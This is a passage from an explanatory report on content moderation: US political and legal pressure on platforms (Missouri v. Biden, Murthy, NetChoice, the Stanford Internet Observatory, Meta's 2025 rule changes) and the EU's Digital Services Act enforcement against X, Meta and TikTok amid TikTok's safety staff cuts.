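The increase in hate looks real, but the staff cuts can't explain all of it, because Musk was also restoring banned accounts. X told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 suspended for hateful conduct, and that it gave them no extra scrutiny. A fully staffed team following Musk's rules would have reinstated those accounts too.

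### What should companies publish instead?

No single number can replace headcount, but companies could publish a few that are harder to misread:

- Hours of human review per month in each language, with the moderators' employer, location and average time in the job. This would have shown the move from Barcelona, and it would count part-time reviewers properly.
- The number of engineers, policy writers and investigators, each reported separately. Twitter's largest percentage cuts were to groups like these, and a total that includes thousands of reviewers hides them.
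- Prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules. People would have to check a random sample of views for this, including posts that nobody reported. When a company changes its rules, it should also publish the result under the old ones for a year, or it could lower prevalence by allowing more.
- Mistakes in both directions, for software and people separately and in each language. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced worldwide figures on precision, which measures how often the company was right when it acted. Precision doesn't reveal how much it missed.
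- The slowest response times as well as the median, along with the number of reports. A median of 12 hours could mean that nearly everyone waits half a day, or that one person in ten waits a month.
- How many product launches safety staff delayed, changed or stopped. A company with many safety staff and no changes to its products might have very safe products, but it's more likely that nobody listens to them.

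Outsiders would need to check the figures. They could report a sample of posts and see what the company does. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried this with posts by paying Twitter subscribers and said the company left up 99 percent of them. The group used its own definition of hate, so a fairer test would have independent judges apply the platform's rules. Barrett reports that Facebook itself suggested government oversight of prevalence, which would give someone outside the company a reason to check how it samples posts to measure prevalence.

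## How did political pressure in the United States turn against moderation?

In 2017 senators asked Facebook why it had removed so little content, but by 2023 the House Judiciary Committee was issuing subpoenas to find out why platforms had taken down so much. Republicans had complained for years that moderators were biased against conservatives, but had few ways to punish the companies until the winter of 2022–23, when they took control of the House and Musk gave sympathetic writers access to Twitter's internal records. Two Republican-led states were also suing the Biden administration and had begun to obtain its emails to Facebook.

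### When does persuasion become coercion?

The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so an official who wants a lawful post taken down may be tempted to get a company to remove it. Courts let officials try to persuade the company but not threaten it.

This line goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 Supreme Court case. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for minors. The commission told them that local police also had the lists and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police then followed up with the distributors. The Court called this a "system of informal censorship".

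To distinguish persuasion from threats, several appeals courts now look at an official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Suppose a health official emails YouTube to say that a video is wrong about measles vaccines. That is persuasion, even if YouTube removes the video within the hour. If the head of an agency investigating YouTube sends the same email and mentions the investigation, it looks much more like a threat.

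The Supreme Court returned to the question in May 2024 in *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, of telling an insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped covering gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Justice Sotomayor wrote that officials can't use their power to suppress speech "directly or (as alleged here) through private intermediaries", as quoted by CBS News. The opinion also treated an offer of leniency as potentially coercive, which matters for companies that have many dealings with the same government.

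The NRA's free speech argument succeeded, but its claim against Vullo failed. In July 2025 an appeals court granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

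### What the White House told Facebook

Missouri and Louisiana filed *Missouri v. Biden* in May 2022. Five social media users joined them, including two epidemiologists who had opposed lockdowns, the anti-mandate activist Jill Hines, and Jim Hoft, who runs the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit. The plaintiffs said federal officials had pushed platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop.

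The most damaging messages appear in *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. In 2021 one White House official told a platform to remove an account "immediately". Another asked Facebook for more information about its policies at least a dozen times. One official accused Facebook of "hiding the ball" on misinformation, and a day later a colleague wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". When Facebook left up a popular post by a well-known commentator, an official complained, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection".

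The dispute became public in July 2021, when President Biden said platforms were "killing people". A few days later, a White House official said the administration was reviewing the platforms' legal liability. Facebook asked officials how to repair the relationship and expanded the list of false claims it removed. It also began taking down posts by the "disinfo dozen", a group of influencers the White House had complained about, although it had previously said they weren't breaking its rules.

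This is good evidence that officials overreached. They used angry language and hinted at consequences, and Facebook seemed worried in its replies. The White House couldn't repeal Section 230 without Congress, but it had influence over the agencies that regulate Facebook. The evidence has limits, though, because Facebook sometimes refused requests and had started removing Covid misinformation in 2020, before Biden took office. One official also wrote that he thought Facebook should only slow the spread of posts expressing hesitancy about vaccines, not remove them.

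### From the 2023 injunction to the Supreme Court

On 4 July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana restricted contact between platforms and much of the federal government. In his *Memorandum Ruling on Request for Preliminary Injunction*, he wrote that the case "arguably involves the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history".

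The Fifth Circuit agreed that some officials had probably broken the law, but it narrowed the order. It removed the State Department and Anthony Fauci's institute, for example, because it found no evidence that either had coerced a platform. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the finding of coercion and the narrower order. The Biden administration opposed both, and its lawyers warned in *Murthy v. Missouri reply* (2023) that thousands of government employees could face contempt proceedings if a judge disliked what they said to a platform.

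In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the injunction by six votes to three because none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) required each plaintiff to show that a particular official had pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's own posts on it. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that this was likely to happen again.

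Hines came closest to showing that government pressure led Facebook to restrict her posts, but Facebook had begun restricting them before almost all of its communications with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By the time she sued in 2022, the pressure had mostly died down. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, added that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgment.

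Barrett also wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings "appear to be clearly erroneous", in a footnote quoted in the ABA Journal's *5th Circuit 'glossed over complexities,' Supreme Court says*. *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (Masnick, 2026) gives an example. Doughty had treated an obscene email from a Biden official to Instagram as proof of coercion, but the official was complaining that the president's account couldn't gain followers. National Review reported that Justice Alito, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, thought at least one plaintiff did have standing and deserved an injunction.

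The ruling makes this kind of pressure hard to challenge. Users rarely know which email led to which removal. The company may know, but it has to keep dealing with the government and has little reason to sue on behalf of someone whose post it took down.

### The defendants change sides

The case continued after *Murthy*, and Doughty let the plaintiffs look for more evidence of standing. Trump then returned to office and issued an order on his first day accusing the previous administration of having "trampled free speech rights". The government was now defending conduct that the president had condemned. Two of the plaintiffs, the epidemiologists Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, left the case to work for the defendants. Bhattacharya became head of the National Institutes of Health, and Kulldorff joined its parent department.

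The parties settled in March 2026, and Doughty approved the agreement on 25 March, ending the suit, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The restrictions had shrunk a great deal since 2023:

| Date | Order | Main offices restricted | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Doughty's injunction | White House, Surgeon General, CDC, FBI, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), State Department, Fauci's institute | The Fifth Circuit narrowed it |
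| October 2023 | Fifth Circuit's version | White House, Surgeon General, CDC, FBI, CISA | The Supreme Court reversed it in June 2024 |
| March 2026 | Consent decree | Surgeon General, CDC, CISA | In force for ten years |

The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars those three offices from threatening five named platforms to get the plaintiffs' posts suppressed. It doesn't protect other people's posts or bind the White House, which sent the harshest emails. An office that violates the decree gets at least 15 business days to fix the problem, after which the court can order it only to withdraw the statement. Officials can still say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they don't add a threat (Scarcella, 2026, *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties*).

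The consent decree in *Missouri v. Biden* does not conclude that the government censored Americans, and it states that it should not be read as an admission about any allegation. Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, nevertheless announced that the settlement "concludes" the government had censored them (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026). DiResta (2026) argues in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that the government wanted to lose, so the usual bargaining between opponents didn't take place. She is an interested party, having worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, but the text of the decree supports her.

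At the same time, the Justice Department settled a similar suit by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group (Justice Department, 2026). In May it settled another, *Berenson v. Biden*, which it called a "milestone in the battle for free speech" in a second statement (Justice Department, 2026).

### Can a state order platforms to moderate less?

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws that directly limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and industry groups sued. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice*, five days after it decided *Murthy*.

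Justice Kagan's majority opinion still gave the platforms most of what they wanted. She wrote that a state can't interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance", a line quoted in Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained*. She also treated a platform's decisions about which posts to carry in its feed as expression that the First Amendment protects.

The scope of this protection is disputed. According to EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, it covers only a platform's enforcement of its own content rules. Hudson (2024), in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, reports that Alito called most of the opinion "nonbinding dicta", meaning comments that lower courts don't have to follow. Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas*, expected a final answer to take years.

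*Moody* makes it hard for politicians to reduce moderation by statute, and the First Amendment also makes it hard to require more. Investigations and threats are easier because they can work without a judge ruling on them.

### The Twitter Files and the House subpoenas

In the first of the Twitter Files, published in December 2022, the journalist Matt Taibbi used internal messages to describe how Twitter had blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop three weeks before the 2020 election. Twitter had reversed that decision within two days, and its chief executive, Dorsey, had called it a mistake. Taibbi wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the blocking. Later installments showed the FBI sending Twitter lists of accounts that the bureau thought might break the company's rules.

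Readers could reasonably object to the FBI spending its time on this, but the messages didn't show that Twitter had to obey. In June 2023 Twitter's lawyers, who by then worked for Musk, told a court that the files didn't show government coercion. They had a reason to say so, because they were defending the company against Trump's lawsuit over his ban. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, had to leave his home in December 2022 because of threats, after Musk misrepresented his academic writing.

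In January 2023 House Republicans created a subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, led by Jim Jordan, who also chaired the Judiciary Committee. The next month Jordan subpoenaed the heads of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft for their companies' communications with the government about moderation. In July he scheduled a vote to hold Zuckerberg in contempt, then postponed it when Meta handed over more documents.

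Congress is entitled to investigate what federal officials say to companies, and the committee published emails that the public had good reason to see. But the investigation and the lawsuit also discouraged lawful contact between agencies and companies. In November 2023 Meta said that in July, the month of Doughty's injunction, federal agencies had stopped warning it about foreign election interference. The injunction expressly allowed such warnings. Agencies resumed some of this contact in 2024.

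### What happened to the Stanford Internet Observatory?

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, founded Stanford's Internet Observatory in 2019 to study how people abuse online services. For the 2020 election, it joined the University of Washington and two other research groups in the Election Integrity Partnership. Students and analysts looked for false claims about voting, such as a wrong election date, and reported some of them to the platforms, which decided what to do.

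Critics thought the partnership let the government censor indirectly, and some facts supported them. Interns at CISA had helped come up with the idea for the partnership, and some complaints from local election officials reached the researchers through an organization that CISA funded. In its summary of the court's findings, Missouri accuses federal officials of using a "pseudo-private organization" to get around the First Amendment, as reported in Legal Newsline's *Hanahay announces federal consent decree in 1A case*.

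But the partnership had no power over the platforms. By its own count, the platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35 percent of the links it reported. Taibbi wrote that it had persuaded Twitter to label nearly 22 million tweets, but that was the number the researchers had collected to study afterwards.

The Observatory soon faced two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries, according to a Washington Post story excerpted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024). Jordan's committee subpoenaed Stanford's records, and Hines and Hoft sued the researchers in Louisiana. The team had only eight people, and anyone who had to search old emails for the lawyers had little time for research that week. Students who had helped flag posts had to worry that Congress would publish their names.

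Stamos left in November 2023. In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the university hadn't renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, the research manager, and that the lab would do no more work on elections. Michigan Public (2024) reported that others had been told to look for jobs elsewhere. Jordan posted, "Free speech wins again!" (quoted in Jackson, 2024, *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*). Taibbi's *A Rare Win for Free Speech* (2024) more cautiously called the outcome a "seeming win" that might be an illusion.

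Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory and said that its child safety research would continue. It also said the founding grants would soon run out, so the investigations may not have been the only reason for the cuts. But Nightingale's *Election disinfo research group Stanford Internet Observatory to shut down* reproduces a statement in which the university complained about lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry". Donors would also have had to consider whether their grants would end up paying for lawyers. The political attacks probably contributed a good deal to the cuts, for which Jordan took credit.

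In July 2026, Masnick reported that a court had dismissed a censorship suit against disinformation researchers, apparently the one Hines and Hoft had filed, but by then the Observatory had already missed a presidential election.

### Zuckerberg's letter and Meta's new rules

On 26 August 2024, with Trump and Kamala Harris close in the polls, Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan. He said senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook for months in 2021 to censor some Covid posts, including humor and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not objecting more openly. He also said Facebook shouldn't have demoted the Post's laptop story while it waited for fact-checkers.

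Zuckerberg's letter supports the claim that officials pressured Facebook. He also wrote that Facebook made the final decisions itself and takes responsibility for them, which Jordan's supporters quoted less often. The letter isn't neutral evidence of how he responds to politicians, because he wrote it under pressure from Jordan, the committee chairman who had threatened him with contempt a year earlier.

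On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta announced much larger changes. Since late 2016 it had paid outside organizations to fact-check posts, and it showed posts they rated false to fewer people. It ended this program in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes.

Meta also rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". Users could now call gay or transgender people mentally ill, and Meta dropped a rule against comparing women to household objects. Zuckerberg said the old rules on immigration and gender were out of touch with mainstream discussion.

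The change to automated enforcement probably affected more posts. Meta's software had been scanning for every kind of violation, but Meta now said it would focus on illegal material and the most serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser offenses, it would usually wait for a user to complain. Meta would also require a higher level of confidence before its software removed anything.

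Meta had a reasonable argument for some of this. Joel Kaplan, newly promoted to run its global affairs, wrote that one or two out of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Bad moderation also harms people who lose their accounts over a joke. Zuckerberg admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" after the change. Whether the change is worth it depends on how much more abuse gets through, which Meta couldn't have known when it made the decision.

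Finally, Meta said it would move its trust-and-safety teams out of California and base its American content review in Texas, as Blackwell also notes. Zuckerberg suggested that people would worry less about the teams' bias there. Reviewers follow the same rules in Texas as in California, so the move is hard to explain except as politics. It might also lead experienced staff to leave without Meta having to announce layoffs.

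#### Did Meta change its rules because of Trump?

Trump had several ways to hurt Meta. In a book published before the election, he threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if Zuckerberg did anything illegal to influence the vote. Trump's appointees would also control the FTC, which was about to take Meta to trial in an antitrust case. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta had changed its policies because of his threats, he said, "Probably." Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts.

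Zuckerberg may also have believed in the changes. He had complained for years about having to judge political speech, and he had refused to fact-check politicians' ads in 2019. Meta was tired of paying for fact-checks that Republicans attacked as biased. But principle alone would not explain the timing, since he could have acted in 2023 or waited until the summer of 2025. It seems most likely that Trump's victory let Zuckerberg make changes he already wanted and gave him a strong reason to make them quickly and publicly.

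There is more direct evidence of pressure on Meta from Biden's administration than from Trump's. Judge Doughty ordered the release of messages that Biden's staff sent to Facebook, but no court has ordered a similar release of Meta's messages with Trump's team. The case that Trump pressured Meta therefore relies on his public threats and the timing of Meta's policy changes.

Google followed in September 2025, when its lawyers told Jordan that Biden officials had pressed the company to remove Covid videos that didn't break its rules. They said YouTube would let people banned under Covid and election policies it had since dropped apply to return, and that it wouldn't let fact-checkers take action on videos or label them. This political settlement reopened in bulk the decisions that moderators had made one channel at a time.

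### The FTC and the visa rules

In February 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into what it called tech censorship. Until May, it took comments from people who said platforms had banned them, hidden their posts or cut off their income because of their opinions. It reasoned that a company might be deceiving customers if it broke its own stated rules, or breaking antitrust law if it agreed on its policies with competitors. The inquiry imposed no penalty, and the FTC's main binding results against moderation have so far come from its settlements with advertising agencies.

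An FTC inquiry into moderation can be legitimate. If a platform promises to warn users before it bans them and then doesn't, consumer protection law might well apply. But the FTC asked only about platforms that removed too much, and *Moody* suggests that a government can't punish a platform for having the wrong ideological balance. Companies could comply by publishing clearer rules and following them, or by making fewer decisions that anyone might complain about.

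Visa policy affected safety workers personally. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners responsible for censoring Americans. In December, Reuters reported on a cable instructing consular officers to check the work histories of H-1B visa applicants for jobs in content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety. Technology companies use H-1B visas to hire foreign specialists. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the DSA.

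The administration argued that people who help silence Americans have no right to come to the United States. That description may fit a foreign official who orders an American's post removed, but it doesn't fit an engineer in Bangalore who spent three years detecting child abuse images, even though her résumé would contain the same suspicious words. A federal court ruling against the policy, which Masnick reported in July 2026, offers such workers some relief, but someone choosing a career in 2025 could already have decided that payments software was a safer specialty.

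Officials also kept asking platforms to take things down. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Less than two weeks later Facebook removed a Chicago group that tracked the agents, and Bondi publicly credited the Justice Department's "outreach". She said such tools put officers in danger, much as Biden's officials had said vaccine misinformation was costing lives. Sullum (2026) objects in *A Lawsuit Settlement Highlights Trump's Hypocrisy on Government Meddling With Social Media* that the administration condemned its predecessor's interference while continuing to claim authority over online speech.

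The consent decree wouldn't have prevented any of this, because it doesn't bind the Justice Department and protects only the plaintiffs' posts. It also bans only threats intended to get posts suppressed, so a CDC official could threaten a platform for removing too much without violating it.

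## Has the EU's Digital Services Act protected safety teams?

While American officials were discouraging platforms from moderating, the EU was making some of this work compulsory. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. But the law doesn't set a minimum number of moderators, and TikTok cut hundreds of safety jobs in Europe while the European Commission was investigating it.

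### What the law requires

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each must assess its "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. The assessment must consider how the company's own moderation affects those risks, and the company must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. The law suggests adapting the "dedicated resources for content moderation" as one step, but companies can choose others.

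An independent auditor checks all this at least once a year, at the company's expense. Each company must also have a compliance function that is separate from the people who run the service. Its head reports directly to the company's management body, which must approve any removal. This is weaker than the protection the FTC gave Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, whose removal requires a vote of independent directors.

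The management body must also give "adequate resources" to managing the risks, which is as close as the DSA comes to a staffing rule. Another provision does require some staff, because qualified people must supervise decisions on user complaints. If a user complains that software removed their video, for example, the company can't leave the complaint to software alone. A platform therefore couldn't legally dismiss all its moderators, though it might be able to dismiss half of them.

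The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. It can also impose periodic penalties and a period of closer supervision, according to Verdict's *EU preliminary findings note TikTok breached DSA*. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be over $12 billion, more than twice what it paid the FTC in 2019.

If a platform fires half its Polish-speaking moderators, the cut should appear in its next published count of moderators by language. If abuse in Polish then increases, the company should report it in its next risk assessment, and the auditor should object if it doesn't. The Commission can then demand documents and tell the company that its measures are inadequate. The company will probably answer that better software now does the work, and the moderators will have found other jobs before the dispute is settled.

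### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine on a very large platform under the DSA. It didn't publish the decision, but the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released it the following month. The 183 pages cover three violations, as Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, explains:

- **Blue checkmarks.** Twitter used to confirm who an account belonged to before marking it as verified. X sold the same mark to anonymous subscribers.
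- **The advertising archive.** Anyone who wanted a report on an advertiser had to wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if the report was empty. A study of ads shown to French users found only 58 percent of them in the archive.
- **Researchers' access to data.** X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by that May it had rejected 95.8 percent.

None of these violations concerns the number of moderators, although the Commission had asked X in 2024 about the fall in its moderation staff. The closest the decision comes to staffing is the Commission's calculation that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each checkmark application, too little to verify anyone's identity. But X could comply without hiring more reviewers if it stopped presenting the mark as proof of identity.

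The Commission probably began with these violations because they were easier to prove. It described them as "self-explanatory", and its staff could test the archive themselves. To prove that X had too few moderators, they would have to show that more moderators would have reduced a particular risk. Fabbri suggests that harder cases, such as proving that TikTok's feed is addictive, may need investigative tools that the Commission didn't use against X.

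The Commission addressed the decision to Musk personally and to three of his companies. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

### Which findings concern moderation?

The Commission has also issued several preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. A company can read the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The last column of the table gives a rough judgment of whether better moderation would fix the problem.

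| Date | Company | Subject | Would better moderation fix it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | TikTok | Advertising archive | No |
| October 2025 | TikTok and Meta | Researchers' access to data | No |
| October 2025 | Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing decisions | Partly |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | No |
| April 2026 | Meta | Children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram | Partly |
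| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Partly |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | No |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Recommendations that lead users into "rabbit holes" | No |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Mostly |

The October 2025 findings on Meta deal directly with moderation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) says that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content and didn't let users effectively challenge moderation decisions. Meta could redesign its forms without hiring anyone, but easier forms would lead more people to complain, and Meta would need more capacity to answer them.

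The April 2026 findings concern Meta's enforcement of its own minimum age. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the company's measures for keeping out children under 13 didn't seem to work. Enforcing a minimum age is safety work, though software could do much of it. The July findings on TikTok and minors concern the risks of cyberbullying and contact with predators, infoLibre reports.

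The scam findings come closest to an accusation that a company does too little enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* says that millions of deceptive ads produced billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission found that Meta had failed to take measures to detect the fake accounts that post such ads in bulk, and hadn't given users adequate tools to report them.

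The Commission also pointed to evidence that the risk from scam ads had stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual risk assessments. If so, Meta completed four required assessments without making much difference to users. The reports did give the Commission evidence against the company that regulators didn't have before the DSA.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. It said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. These figures don't show how many scams Meta missed. The Commission wants Meta to check more thoroughly who is behind its ads and make suspected scams easier to report. Meta could do much of this without adding reviewers.

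#### Findings about design

Most of the other findings are about how the products work. In February the Commission said TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommendation software, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes similar criticisms of Meta.

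The November findings show why moderators can't solve this kind of problem. A teenager who lingers over a few sad videos may get an endless supply of them, and each may be acceptable under TikTok's rules. The Commission found that the "not interested" button may not help, because the software gives more weight to how long people watch. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos. If the Commission wins, TikTok's engineers will have to change how the software chooses videos, which could protect users better than hiring a thousand moderators.

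The Commission's case about TikTok's advertising archive ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from the company, which avoided a fine by changing its app. TikTok still hadn't been fined under the DSA by early November 2026, according to the Romanian news report *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății mintale a utilizatorilor*.

### TikTok cuts staff under investigation

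TikTok is a hard test of the law because the Commission began investigating it in February 2024, before the company's largest European cuts. In March 2025 the Irish government heard that about 300 TikTok jobs in Dublin were at risk, reportedly in trust and safety, according to *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025) by Eurofound, an EU agency that keeps a database of layoffs. Later that year TikTok cut teams of 150 people in Germany and 300 in the Netherlands, then 300 in London, infoLibre reports.

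TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* says more than 400 people left the London team. The higher figure may include people who weren't moderators. London is a weaker test of the Digital Services Act than the other cities, because Britain is outside the EU and has its own online safety law. But TikTok assigns videos to moderators by language rather than region, so some of the London staff may have reviewed videos for EU users.

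#### Did Dublin lose 300 jobs or 667?

When TikTok announced cuts in Dublin on 1 July 2026, it put 667 posts at risk and planned to create 321 new ones, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). That is a net loss of 346, though TikTok said about 300. The newspaper repeated these figures in *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026), when TikTok announced further cuts, which affected e-commerce rather than safety.

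The net figure better measures how much the Dublin office shrank, but it understates the disruption, because a moderator who lost one of the 667 posts wouldn't necessarily qualify for one of the 321. infoLibre says the 667 were 40 percent of TikTok's Irish staff. That seems too high, because *TikTok could cut around 300 jobs in Ireland* (Biçer, 2026) reports that the company had more than 2,000 employees there, which would make the 667 about a third at most.

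Most of the lost jobs were in the trust-and-safety division, and others were in AI data services and operations (Eurofound, 2026). The safety division in Dublin wrote rules and managed moderation for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America, so the cuts could have effects well beyond Ireland.

#### Does software do the work better?

TikTok said it wanted to move resources from "legacy frontline tasks" to more specialized jobs that require judgment, and that it was concentrating staff in fewer offices. It told The Straits Times that it would keep improving safety through new technology, but it didn't attribute the 2026 cuts to AI.

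TikTok's main evidence for automation is that software already does most of the removals. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them automatically. Software didn't remove the rest, which could be as many as 5.6 million of the removed videos, or about 60,000 a day. TikTok also says that 99 percent of the material its AI removed earlier in the year came down before any user reported it.

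These percentages don't show that software does the job better than people. Like Facebook's 97 percent figure for hate speech, they leave out the harmful posts that stayed up, and they don't show how many harmless videos the software took down. One TikTok worker told reporters that a model for detecting guns had mistaken hand gestures for weapons, and that another could mistake stains on a wall for blood. Staff also said the software failed to detect when users chose emoji to get around the rules. These are anecdotes from people whose jobs were at risk, and human moderators make mistakes too.

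Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok videos for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what the software misses. In an open letter about the Dublin cuts, the Communications Workers' Union argued more broadly that software doesn't write the rules or deal with regulators, and that a company using more of it needs more skilled people to check for errors. The union wants to save its members' jobs, but TikTok's plan gives it good reason to worry. The Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok* reports that the company intended to move quality assurance to other regional offices. The work could continue there, but the people doing it might know less about European languages and politics.

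Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială va decide ce vezi pe internet* reports that in Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called the cuts a real risk to users' lives. She questioned whether TikTok could keep people safe with fewer staff. Her committee can summon executives and embarrass them, but it can't order TikTok to keep its moderators.

#### The regulators' response

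The union's letter listed EU investigations into TikTok's design, its protection of minors and its handling of election risks, and national investigations in Ireland, France and Spain. None of these investigations stopped the cuts. The Commission issued its findings on minors within days of the Dublin announcement, and its findings on rabbit holes in November. The reported criticisms in both concern TikTok's design and its protection of users, not the job losses.

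Irish employment law gave the Dublin staff more immediate help than the DSA did. TikTok had to consult them before making redundancies, and it offered departing staff a lump sum that included a month's pay for each year of service. In Kuala Lumpur, where TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, also cut jobs that week, an employee wrote that staff lost their building access before they arrived at work and that guards escorted people out three at a time. Dublin's moderators were treated better, but the consultation didn't prevent the job cuts.

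TikTok might have cut more without the DSA. To test this, we would need to know the shares of safety staff it cut inside and outside the EU, but it hasn't published comparable figures. The law did not keep staffing levels fixed, since the number of TikTok's EU moderators fell sharply while the law was in force.

### American opposition to the law

The Trump administration has helped the platforms resist the DSA. When Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking program in the US in January 2025, he said the company would work with Trump to oppose foreign governments that wanted more censorship. That August, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with European rules could violate US law. Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies.

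The pressure increased after the EU fined X. US trade officials threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, and the State Department announced a US entry ban on former EU commissioner Thierry Breton.

Republican critics have one reasonable concern, which is that a European demand could lead a company to remove an American's lawful post, since platforms often use the same rules worldwide. This objection doesn't fit the X decision very well, because correcting the three violations wouldn't require X to remove anyone's posts. X would have to give the public more information about its ads and let more researchers study its service.

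There is some evidence that the pressure slowed enforcement. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had delayed its decision on X during trade talks with the United States. In October, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*, Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights complained that the X case still had no final decision after almost two years. The Commission fined X six weeks later.

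But American pressure can't be the only reason for the delays. TikTok's parent is Chinese, and the Commission hadn't fined TikTok after more than two and a half years of investigation. The Commission has also kept bringing new accusations against American companies, issuing three sets of preliminary findings against Meta in 2026. American pressure may still have made it more reluctant to impose large fines, but we can't tell that from preliminary findings.

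### Procedures without a minimum staff

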